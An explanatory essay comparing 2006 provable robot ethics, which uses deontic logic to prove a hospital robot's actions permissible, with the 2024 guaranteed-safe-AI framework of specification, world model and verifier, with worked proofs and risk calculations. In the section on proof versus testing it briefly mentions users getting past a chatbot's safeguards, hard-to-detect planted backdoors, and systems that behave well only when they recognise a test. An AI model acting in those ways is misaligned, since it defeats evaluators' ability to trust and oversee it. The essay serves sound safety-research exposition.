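# From provable robot ethics to guaranteed-safe AI: what carried over and what changed

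## The two research programmes and the logic they rely on

Provable robot ethics and guaranteed safe AI are two research programmes that aim to control machines by mathematical proof. Provable robot ethics took shape in the mid-2000s as a branch of machine ethics, the study of how to make machines follow ethical principles when they make decisions. Researchers working on software verification and on the risks of very capable AI named guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) in 2024. Their founding paper lists seven research agendas as central examples of the approach, and none comes from machine ethics. Yet the two programmes' designs have much the same parts: a set of rules, a description of the world, a check on actions, a system to constrain, and a proof.

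*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that a robot should perform only actions that a computer can prove permissible under an ethical code, a set of moral rules that people choose and write in formal logic. If automated reasoning cannot settle whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends its behaviour and people decide. The three researchers, all at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had in mind hospital robots that would operate on patients and give medication, and robots on the battlefield. Bringsjord's lecture slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), add law enforcement. The robots they imagined would already reason from explicit rules, so an ethical code could be added as further rules.

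*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should give an AI system a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A procedure called the verifier produces this guarantee relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The paper focuses on powerful, highly autonomous systems, including systems more intelligent than people. Such systems today get their behaviour from training, but the proposal leaves open how developers build them, and the guarantee should hold even if nobody can interpret their internal workings.

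Both groups distrust testing. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that software can succeed in every trial and still fail the next time, whereas a proof covers all cases. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a test driver intervening. This suggests a low failure rate only while road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They add that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Bringsjord told his audience that "logic is our only hope", but the Rensselaer paper of the same year allows that some other approach might work. Dalrymple and colleagues want to use both testing and proof.

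### Timeline

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in the April issue of Wired, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endangered the human species. The Rensselaer group presented *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* at the machine ethics symposium of AAAI (2005), an association of AI researchers, and wrote its methodology paper in May 2006, partly as a reply to Joy. From 2007 Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on an "ethical governor" for armed robots; Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) drew attention to his first long report. In the 2010s researchers applied model checking (explained below) to ethical agents. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) appeared in April, and Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) published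 *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) released the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in July 2016. In September 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro released *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which they call a manifesto. The GS AI paper of May 2024 has seventeen authors, including Sanjit Seshia, Tegmark and Omohundro, and names Joy among those who warned early that advanced AI might threaten human survival. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme of this kind, originally directed by Dalrymple. On 28 November 2025 it announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, dates the revised plan to May 2026.

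### Formal languages, axioms and proofs

A formal language is a notation with a fixed vocabulary and grammar, so that a computer can decide which strings of symbols are formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues use a tiny one with two names, mary and tom, and one relation, Loves, which takes two names. Loves(mary, tom) is a formula, but Loves(mary) is not, because it lacks a second name. Their practical reason for using such notation in 2006 was that machines could not work with English, so nobody could hand a robot Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and ask it to comply. Language models have removed that obstacle, but formal notation is still needed because a computer can check a proof mechanically only if every formula in it has an exact form.

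An axiom is a formula that a proof takes for granted. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Here is a shortened version of the Rensselaer example:

1. Loves(mary, tom). This is an axiom.
2. For all x and y, if Loves(x, y) then Loves(y, x). This is also an axiom.
3. If Loves(mary, tom) then Loves(tom, mary). This comes from line 2, with mary for x and tom for y.
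4. Loves(tom, mary). This comes from lines 1 and 3 by modus ponens, the rule that allows anyone who has P and "if P then Q" to write down Q.

A proof checker is a small program that tests each line of such a list against the rules. It accepts the four lines above but would reject them if line 4 read Loves(tom, tom). Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say an adequate checker takes a few hundred lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people could safely accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust, because the check does not depend on who wrote the proof.

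Some formulas have no proof. Without line 2, Loves(tom, mary) can no longer be proved. This can be shown with a counter-model, a situation in which the remaining axiom is true and the conclusion is false. In the counter-model here, Mary loves Tom but he does not love her.

A logic is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Modus ponens is a sound rule. It lets us infer "the street is wet" from "if it rains, the street is wet" and "it is raining". Reversing the rule, so that we infer "it is raining" from "the street is wet", would be unsound, because a cleaning lorry might have wet the street. In GS AI, the word also applies to probabilities. A verifier's upper bound on the chance of failure is sound if the true chance is no higher than the bound. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, "at most once in 1,000" is a sound but loose bound, and "at most once in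 100,000" is unsound.

Soundness concerns only the step from premises to conclusion. Line 2 of the example is false of real people, whose love often goes unreturned, but the checker correctly accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the premises. A proof shows that *if* the premises are true, the conclusion is true. It does not show whether Tom actually loves Mary. Every guarantee in either programme is conditional in this way, however long the proof and however reliable the checker.

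### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In its standard version, ○P means "it ought to be the case that P". If P is "the patient receives pain medication" and ¬ means "not", then ○P means the medication is obligatory and ○¬P means it is forbidden. ¬○¬P means it is permitted, since there is no obligation to withhold it.

One of the system's own axioms for these operators is ○P → ¬○¬P, where the arrow means "if … then". Under this axiom, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so no consistent code can both require and forbid the medication. Another axiom, ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q), allows one obligation to be derived from others. For example, if it ought to be the case that someone records the dose if the patient receives the drug, and the patient ought to receive the drug, then someone ought to record the dose. A further rule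 allows ○ to be put in front of a formula, but only if the formula has a proof. Without that restriction, anything that happened to be true would also be obligatory.

The logic does not supply the ethical code, and a proof from a harsh code is as valid as a proof from a more humane one. Bringsjord and colleagues decline to choose among ethical theories, and one of the codes in their hospital example requires a robot to delay a patient's pain medication to save money.

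### Model checking

Model checking instead provides guarantees by exhaustively searching the states a system can be in. It shares the usual set-up of formal verification described by Seshia and colleagues, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and checks whether the property holds. If it does not, the verifier normally produces a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation.

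*Trustworthy AI* (2020) uses freedom from deadlock as its standard example of a property. In a small example, two programs share two locks, A and B, and each needs both to do its job, after which it releases them. The first program takes A and then B, while the second takes B and then A. Each program can hold zero, one or two locks, which gives nine combinations, but only six are reachable because the programs can't hold the same lock at once. The model checker examines all six and finds one deadlock: the first program holds A and waits for B, while the second holds B and waits for A. The counterexample is the two steps that lead to this state. If both programs take A first, only five states are reachable, none of them is a deadlock, and the checker confirms that the property holds.

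The answer covers every possible run of the model, which testing could not do, but it holds only for the model. If the model leaves out a third program that uses the same locks, the "yes" no longer applies. Larger systems are also harder to check because the combinations multiply. Ten programs with three stages each have up to 59,049 combinations, and real software has vastly more.

### Neural networks

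Seshia and colleagues observe that in traditional uses of verification, engineers know exactly what the system is, for example a C program or a circuit. A neural network, by contrast, is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples. One unit of a network might take two brightness readings from a camera, 0.9 and 0.2, multiply them by the weights 2 and −1, and add the results to get 1.6. If anything above 1 counts as "person", the output is "person". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set these weights by adjusting them until the outputs fitted the examples.

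A neural network's arithmetic is exact, so it can be analysed mathematically, but there are two obstacles to verifying it. One is scale. Seshia and colleagues already thought thousands of weights a challenge, and large language models have billions. The other applies even to small networks. To verify that a network recognises people, someone must first write a formula for what a person looks like in camera readings, and nobody has one. Supporters of GS AI draw different conclusions. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. The 2024 paper keeps the network and puts a check around it.

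### The trusted base

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a small bridge will stand. The girders can carry 60 tonnes and she expects at most 40 tonnes of traffic, so she concludes that the bridge will stand. The calculation is valid, and any checker would pass it. Then a quarry opens nearby, and the bridge collapses under 80 tonnes of queuing lorries because her assumption about the heaviest load was wrong.

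The trusted base of a guarantee is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not establish. For the bridge, it includes the load, the strength of the steel, the theory of how girders bend, and whether the builders followed the drawings. Better theory is still worth having. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood structures better. The figures do not separate the effect of better calculation from that of better steel or better traffic estimates, which belong to the trusted base.

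For a hospital robot of the 2006 kind, the trusted base includes the translation of the ethical code into logic, the formulas that describe the wards and patients, and the sensors that supply the robot's facts. People learn whether a sensor is reliable by testing it, which blurs the contrast between proof and testing. For a GS AI system, the base includes the safety specification, the world model, the checker and the hardware. The hardware matters because, as the 2024 paper notes, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines.

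*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reply to someone who would rather rely on tests, because tests rest on the usually unwritten assumption that future conditions will resemble those of the trial. It is a weaker reply to the quarry example, because an engineer can write down the load she assumes but cannot list every change in the world that would make that assumption wrong.

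The Rensselaer proof also needs the premise that a robot under a sufficiently strict obligation does what it is obliged to do. The Rensselaer researchers call this premise natural, and it seemed a modest assumption for a machine that runs on rules its builders wrote.

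## How a robot's action was proved permissible in 2006

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proof that any robot working under an ethical code takes only permissible actions. They also wanted proof that it performs every relevant action that is obligatory for it, except where the available actions tie or conflict. A robot nurse that never moved might meet the first requirement, but it would fail the second by never delivering a drug that the code obliges it to deliver.

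After people choose a code and write it in a deontic logic, they have to mechanise that logic by giving a computer the logic's axioms and rules of inference, so that the computer can build and check proofs. Bringsjord adds in his lecture slides that people must be able to read every proof in ordinary English.

### What goes into a proof

The premises come from three sets of formulas. The first is the ethical code, which in a hospital would need to classify specific medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. The code need not follow a single ethical theory. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine overseers who weigh costs and benefits when they regulate doses of painkillers but apply strict duties to mercy killing. The second set is the general ontology, which covers the non-ethical concepts that the code presupposes, such as agents, actions, events and time.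 Its formulas state general truths, such as that if noon is later than ten o'clock and ten o'clock is later than nine, then noon is later than nine. The third set describes the particular domain in which the robot works, down to the hospital's floor plan. The second and third sets together make up the robot's domain theory.

A verdict can depend on all of these. Suppose a code forbids robots to take patients on ventilators out of the intensive care unit, and a robot considers wheeling such a patient to room 12. To conclude that the code forbids this, the robot also needs the floor plan, which puts room 12 outside the unit, and the general truth that anyone in a room outside the unit is outside the unit.

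The Rensselaer researchers wanted people to be able to oversee the reasoning, so they chose a proof style called natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue. Mathematicians suppose something, see what follows, then drop the supposition and keep an "if … then" statement linking the two. Many automatic provers instead use a technique called resolution, whose output hardly anyone can follow. The researchers also required an interactive system in which a person can put questions to automatic provers and use the answers in further reasoning.

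### Two robots in intensive care

The worked example is set in an imagined hospital in 2020, where two robots look after two patients overnight. Robot R1 cares for H1, who is on life support but should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 cares for H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very expensive. R1 can terminate H1's life support without human authorisation (an action called *term*) to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 can delay H2's medication (*delay*) to save the hospital money.

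Standard deontic logic can express that the medication ought to arrive, but not that R2 ought to bring it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic that the philosopher John Horty had developed and Murakami had axiomatized in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004). It has an operator for "R1 sees to it that P", abbreviated below to Does(R1, P), and another for "R1 ought to see to it that P", abbreviated to Ought(R1, P).

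*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a simple account of the two operators (STIT is short for "seeing to it that"). Each robot has two options, so four courses of events are possible that night. R1 terminates life support in two of them and leaves it on in the other two. R1 sees to it that P if P is true in every course of events compatible with the option it takes. By leaving the machine on, R1 sees to it that H1 stays on life support, but not that both patients fare well, because R2 may still withhold the drug. R1 *ought* to see to it that P if P is true in every course of events compatible with one of R1's best options. There is always at least one best option, and what R1 ought to do does not depend on which option it actually takes.

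Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four courses of events with plus and minus signs:

- Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, ¬delay) → (+!!), the best outcome, in which both patients get their treatment.
- Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, delay) → (−), which is bad, though not very bad by comparison.
- Does(R1, term) and Does(R2, ¬delay) → (−!), which is worse, since H1 loses life support.
- Does(R1, term) and Does(R2, delay) → (−!!), the worst outcome.

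They then offer four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1 (J → Ought(R1, term)). J\* includes J (J\* → J) and extends the harshness to R2 (J\* → Ought(R2, delay)). O is closer to common sense and covers R2 (O → Ought(R2, ¬delay)). O\* includes O (O\* → O) and extends its benevolence to R1 (O\* → Ought(R1, ¬term)).

For each code the overseers ask whether the best outcome follows from it.

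| Code in force | What the robots ought to do | Outcome if both comply | Proof of (+!!)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 terminates life support | (−!) or (−!!) | No |
| J\* | R1 terminates life support, R2 delays the drug | (−!!) | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | (+!!) or (−!) | No |
| O\* | R1 does not terminate life support, R2 does not delay the drug | (+!!) | Yes |

A "no" here means only that no proof exists. Under O, for instance, there is a counter-model in which R2 brings the drug and R1 switches off the life support, since O contains nothing about R1. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best result is obtainable only under O\*, which is a little too strong, because R1 might happen to leave the life support on under O as well. O\* differs in that it rules out every other result, provided that the robots comply.

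Much of the ethical judgment is already in the ranking. In Horty's theory, one option dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. R1 does better to leave life support on whether R2 delays the drug, because (−) beats (−!!), or brings it, because (+!!) beats (−!). Likewise, R2 does better to bring the drug whatever R1 does. Applying Horty's theory to this ranking therefore gives the obligations of O\* directly, and J conflicts with the ranking. Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure outcomes and do not derive obligations from them. But their queries can only find the code that fits a ranking people have already supplied, and a hospital administrator who ranked saved money and harvested organs highest would get J\* by the same procedure.

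### The derivation

The 2006 paper gives the answers to the four queries and leaves the proofs to the reader. The proof for O\* is short:

1. O\*. This is the supposition that O\* is the code in force.
2. O\* → O. This is part of the code.
3. O. This comes from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens.
4. O → Ought(R2, ¬delay). This is part of the code.
5. Ought(R2, ¬delay). This comes from lines 3 and 4.
6. O\* → Ought(R1, ¬term). This is part of the code.
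7. Ought(R1, ¬term). This comes from lines 1 and 6.
8. Ought(R1, Ought(R1, ¬term)) and Ought(R2, Ought(R2, ¬delay)). These come from lines 7 and 5 by a nesting step, explained below.
9. For either robot R and any P, Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) → Does(R, P). This is the compliance premise.
10. Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, ¬delay). These come from lines 8 and 9.
11. Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, ¬delay) → (+!!). This is part of the ranking.
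12. (+!!). This comes from lines 10 and 11.

Up to line 8, the proof concerns only what the robots ought to do. Only line 9 connects this to line 10, which concerns what they actually do.

### The compliance premise

Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations. An obligation to see to it that P is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P. In their example, you may have a duty to arrive at a meeting on time, but your duty is more demanding if you also have a duty to see to it that you have that duty. The four codes contain only plain obligations, so this assumption does not apply to them until something turns a plain obligation into a stringent one.

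The axioms in van Berkel and Lyon, in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, which builds on Murakami's system, supply the missing step. They use the notion of what is settled, meaning true at this moment whatever any agent chooses. For R1 the step goes as follows:

- R1 ought to see to it that life support continues (line 7).
- It is therefore possible that R1 has this obligation, because whatever is the case is possible.
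- It is therefore settled that R1 has it, because one axiom makes any possible obligation of the moment a settled one.
- R1 therefore ought to see to it that it has this obligation, because another axiom turns every settled truth into something the agent ought to see to.

The last of these axioms oddly implies that if today is Tuesday, R1 ought to see to it that today is Tuesday. This is mathematically harmless, but it removes the contrast that the meeting example was meant to illustrate. Every plain obligation becomes stringent, and the compliance premise amounts to the claim that each robot does everything it ought to do. Van Berkel and Lyon also define a "deliberative" ought that applies only to what could still turn out otherwise. If the outer "ought" in the premise is deliberative, no obligation is stringent, because obligations are settled, and so the premise never applies. Neither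 reading picks out a special class of weighty duties.

Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that the premise itself could be proved. They liken it to a theorem of ordinary modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity) that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The closest counterpart in van Berkel and Lyon's system is the axiom that possible obligations are settled, but we can use that axiom only to infer one obligation from another. If R1 ought to see to something, the axioms imply that R1 can see to it, but not that R1 does.

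The premise "R1 does what it ought to do" also cannot be a theorem because O\* would then contradict the example's stipulation that R1 is able to terminate life support. A theorem holds in every course of events open at the moment, so under O\* there would be no open course of events in which R1 terminates life support. The premise therefore has to be an assumption about how these particular machines will behave.

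Lyon and van Berkel give an example of an agent who does not do what she ought to do. Jade is cycling to her office in London. She ought to keep left, she can keep left, and she chooses to keep right. These three statements are consistent. The same can happen in the hospital example. O\* is in force and R1 ought to leave life support on, but R1 switches it off. Every formula in the code is true in that situation, and the outcome is (−!). So without line 9, the best outcome cannot be proved even under O\*.

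The assumption is not outlandish for a robot of the 2006 kind. If its control program looks for a proof and sends a command to the motors only when it finds one, compliance depends on whether the program and the motors work, which engineers know how to investigate. But the 2006 paper only asks readers to imagine such a control system. It also does not cover what a robot should do after somebody has breached an obligation. The paper acknowledges this gap and connects it with a paradox that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

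### What remains without the premise

In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) redid the hospital example without a compliance premise. They translated the codes and the ranking into standard deontic logic, relying on Murakami's finding that Horty's logic is essentially the same. In their version, "it ought to be that P" means that P is true in every ideal world, where an ideal world is one in which everyone satisfies all the norms. They assumed that O\* was in force and that some ideal world lacked the best outcome, and an automatic prover found a contradiction in under three seconds. Further tests showed that J, J\* and O were not sufficient for the best outcome.

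This is a real proof, but it establishes only that the best outcome *ought* to occur. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015), a shorter version by the same researchers, says the desired outcome is "guaranteed" if the right code is operative. That guarantee holds only in ideal worlds, which are by definition worlds where the robots comply, so it assumes compliance.

Either logic still gives a verdict on each action. Line 7 makes it obligatory for R1 to leave life support on, and whatever is obligatory is also permissible. This follows without any assumption about R1's future behaviour. The proof of permissibility that the method requires before every action therefore does not need the compliance premise, although the guarantee that the patients will be all right does.

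### When there is no verdict

When the robots stop because they have no verdict, a team of human overseers works out whether the action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory, using both its own reasoning and automatic provers. In his slides, Bringsjord says people are involved because "machines are such dim reasoners". He also says that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do ethical reasoning.

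Under code O, a robot can end up without a verdict even when the prover works perfectly, because O contains nothing about R1. From O alone, nobody can prove that R1 ought to terminate life support, that it ought not to, or that either one in particular is permissible. The logic does establish that at least one of the two is permissible, but not which. R1 must therefore stop and ask under the 2006 rule. Bringsjord and colleagues expect a realistic code to place every basic action in one of the three categories, which would provide a verdict for any action its writers had thought of.

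The 2006 rule requires a proof that an action is permissible before the robot may take it. Lyon and van Berkel describe a different test, compliance checking, which passes a choice unless the code and the facts entail an obligation to the contrary. In their example, Yara has promised to return a hammer before noon and wonders whether she may take the car. Nothing implies that she ought not to, so she may. Under code O, the same test would let R1 terminate life support, because O entails no obligation to refrain. The 2006 rule would have stopped the robot. Requiring a proof seems right for an intensive care unit but too demanding for everyday choices like Yara's.

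Stopping can also harm patients. If R2 suspends its behaviour while H2 is waiting for pain medication, the medication is late, which O and O\* were supposed to prevent. The rule protects patients from harmful actions better than from harmful omissions, and it is hard to reconcile with the demand that robots perform all their obligatory actions. How much this matters depends on how quickly the overseers answer, and no proof in the example includes their response time.

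A robot may also be unable to tell that it will never reach a verdict. In principle, a computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem of the hospital logic. This is not true of more expressive logics, which can quantify over all robots and all people, as Asimov's First Law does. In those logics, a program may find a proof if one exists, but no program can recognise every case in which none exists. A practical robot would need a time limit after which it stops searching and calls someone.

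People also have to supply the ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their approach is "impotent" if humans cannot formulate one for the robots in question. They recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations in which ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. This is a substantial restriction, but it depends on people to observe it, because nothing in the method prevents a company from deploying a robot without a code.

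### What the group had built

In the journal version of the 2006 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues report that they had "successfully implemented and demonstrated" the approach. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello had presented the implementation in a 2005 symposium paper. They encoded natural-deduction rules for Horty's logic in Athena, an interactive proof system, and used it to check an example proof. They had earlier implemented a logic of knowledge in a similar way, and found that the two implementations could share much of their code.

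The 2006 paper explains how to encode the hospital example so that readers can check it with an ordinary automatic prover. "Ought" and "not" become the functions o and n, and a predicate T marks theorems, so the rule about R1 in O\* becomes O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term))). According to the paper, the proofs are easy as long as one assumes that obligations are stringent.

The demonstration took place only in logic, with an imaginary ward and two robots that were names in formulas. The 2006 paper reports no trial in a hospital. Lyon and van Berkel credit the 2005 work as an important early step but point out that it lacked a search procedure guaranteed to finish, an automatic way to construct explicit proofs, and an explanation for the user when a search fails. They show that a naive search can run forever on a short formula about two agents with two options each, because every attempt to refute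 it creates a new situation to check. A robot that relied on such a search might never ask for help. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm detects these loops and always stops, with either a proof or a counter-model that a person can inspect.

The Rensselaer group itself moved on to a richer language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) describes its operators for knowledge, belief and intention, and a rule for inferring that an agent intends to act when it has an obligation and believes it has that obligation.

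## How the 2024 framework defines a safety guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee that can be either a yes-or-no result, like those of the 2006 hospital proofs, or a numerical one, such as "the chance that this system harms a patient is at most 1%".

The 2024 framework defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a safety specification, a world model and a verifier produce together. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possibilities. The verifier should give a quantitative assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

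The strongest assurance is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. This is much weaker, because an estimate that will eventually be right may still be badly wrong when someone has to decide whether to switch the system on. They seem to agree, since they say strong guarantees need at least a bound on what the verifier has left uncovered after a finite time.

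The framework includes a world model because harm happens outside the machine. Without one, a verifier can establish facts only about the machine's inputs and outputs, such as that a nursing robot never issues more than three commands to give a dose. It can't establish whether three doses would hurt the patient, because that depends on the patient's body.

### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the 2024 paper restates the definition as the tuple, or ordered list, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The definition uses three sets: the actions open to the system (A), the possible states of the world (S), and the observations the system can make (O). States and observations differ because a robot does not see everything. For example, the state includes how well a patient's kidneys work, but the robot may observe only a number on a monitor.

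- π is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible action. In symbols, π: (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A), where the star allows a history of any length and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions.
- m is the world model. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world is in next. In symbols, m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where P means "sets of".
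- ψ is the safety specification. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The number might be the highest probability of harm that the model allows.
- V is the verifier, an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1, for example an interval that contains the true value.

A system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in "some permissible set", for example the numbers from 0 to 0.01.

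The world model may return a *set* of distributions because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who tosses a fair coin knows the odds but not the result, so a single distribution is enough. Someone who draws a ball from an urn with unknown contents does not know the odds either, so the model needs a set with one distribution for each mixture of balls the urn might contain. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

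The verifier may also be an algorithm that never finishes and keeps improving its answer. For example, it might return the interval from 0 to 0.05 after a minute and from 0 to 0.012 after an hour. The inclusion sign in the condition for this case, given in a footnote to the appendix, appears to be reversed. As printed, the condition requires later intervals to contain earlier ones, but the footnote describes the estimates as increasingly accurate.

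A more serious gap is that the tuple omits two requirements of the verbal definition. It does not require anyone to deliberate about the specification, or the world model to be complete or even true. If m describes a world in which no drug ever harms anybody, ψ is 0 for every policy, so every system meets the formal definition.

### The hospital robot with numbers

Suppose robot R2 gives patient H2 a painkiller, and each dose causes harm with a probability p between 0.001 and 0.003, independently of the other doses. The overseers accept a total risk of 0.01 for the night. H2 gets through n doses unharmed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

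| Doses | Chance of harm if p = 0.001 | Chance of harm if p = 0.003 | Within the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0090 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.0119 | No |

Here π is R2's policy for deciding when to give a dose, m contains the range for p, and ψ is the worst-case chance of harm. A policy that never gives more than three doses passes, but one that gives four fails. Failing means only that there is no guarantee, since four doses would be well within the limit if p were really 0.001.

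If the designers had replaced the range with a single best guess of 0.002, five doses would have passed, with a calculated risk of just under 0.01. But if the true value were 0.003, those five doses would carry a risk of about 0.015.

A verifier can bound the total risk without assuming that the harms from the three doses are independent. It could multiply 3 by 0.003 and return the interval from 0 to 0.009, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But this bound assumes that each dose has at most a 0.003 probability of causing harm. If the drug builds up in the body and the third dose harms with probability 0.006, the total is about 0.012. The verifier's arithmetic would still be correct, but H2 would face more risk than the overseers accepted.

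The calculation does not depend on how R2 decides when a dose is due. Even if a neural network timed the doses by reading H2's face, the bound would hold as long as something reliably stopped R2 after the third dose.

A robot that gives no doses passes with ψ = 0 and leaves H2 in extreme pain all night. An idle system would also pass a sample specification in ARIA's first programme thesis, which requires that, with a probability of at least 99.99%, the AI system harms nobody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under code O\* of the hospital example, by contrast, R2 would breach an obligation if it gave no doses. Developers can fix this by adding a specification for the task, and ARIA's thesis provides for specifications of task success as well as safety, but the definition of GS AI doesn't require one.

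### The formulas of 2006 beside the parts of 2024

If every probability is 0 or 1, a GS AI verifier that returns a proof does what the automatic prover did in 2006, which is to show that a verdict follows from premises about the rules and premises about the world. In both designs, people choose the rules, and the rules are separate from the facts. The other parts of the two designs match only loosely.

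| Role | 2006 | 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Ethical code | Safety specification ψ | Obligations of particular robots against a number for a whole policy |
| Description of the world | General ontology and domain formulas | World model m | Standing facts against predictions |
| Check | Prover and proof system | Verifier V | Proof only, against proof, bound or estimate |
| Constrained system | Robot, with the compliance premise | Policy π | Assumed behaviour against examined behaviour |

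The ethical code sorts actions into obligatory, permitted and forbidden, but the specification does not. The "permissible set" in the 2024 definition contains levels of risk rather than actions.

The 2006 domain theory mostly states facts, such as which room lies on which corridor. In the hospital example, only the four ranking formulas connect the robots' actions to results, and each combines a prediction with a value judgment. The formula for (+!!), for example, implies both that the two patients will get their treatment and that nothing better could happen. A GS AI system separates the two, with the prediction in the world model and the value judgment in the specification. This seems better to me, because a pharmacologist can then dispute the range for p without reopening the question of how much risk a patient should bear.

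The biggest difference is that the 2024 definition does not assume that the robot obeys. The 2006 proof does not describe how R1 or R2 chooses its actions and relies on the compliance premise instead. In the 2024 definition, the policy is one of the verifier's inputs, so the verifier has to establish how the system behaves. The definition still makes a smaller assumption, that the machine on the ward runs the policy the verifier examined. ARIA's revised thesis of 2026 lists this among its open problems, since people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

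### Is proof better than testing?

Bringsjord and colleagues distinguish "inductive" trust, which rests on successful trials, from "deductive" trust, which rests on a proof. They regard inductive trust as unreliable.

The 2024 argument is more specific. In an evaluation, as ARIA's first thesis describes it, testers put a finite list of questions to a model and estimate from the answers how often it behaves unsafely. Users can ask other questions or build the model into programs that call it repeatedly, so untested conditions vastly outnumber tested ones. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can, and if they fail, this shows only that those people did not find a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone may have planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without its trigger, and that a system may recognise a test and behave well only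 during it.

Tests can still yield numbers, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not quite claim otherwise. They grant that a million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one per million miles. (This is weak evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles.) They object that conditions may change after the test.

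A critic can make the same objection to the proof about H2. The figure of 0.003 has to come from patient data. To be 95% confident that a dose harms at most three people in 1,000, researchers need about 1,000 doses without harm. This is the kind of induction that the 2006 paper calls unreliable, and any error in it passes into the conclusion. The proof also does not reduce the amount of data needed, because about 300 harmless three-dose courses, or 900 doses, would directly support the claim that the risk from a course stays within the limit of 0.01, with the same confidence.

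The contrast between inductive and deductive trust is therefore overstated. A proof still relies on induction, but about drugs, wards and sensors rather than the robot's behaviour. This is often an improvement. A second robot with a different schedule needs a new calculation but no new patient trials, and a drug, unlike an AI system, can't detect that it is being tested and behave better. The approach works less well where the world model has to describe people, because they change their behaviour in response to machines.

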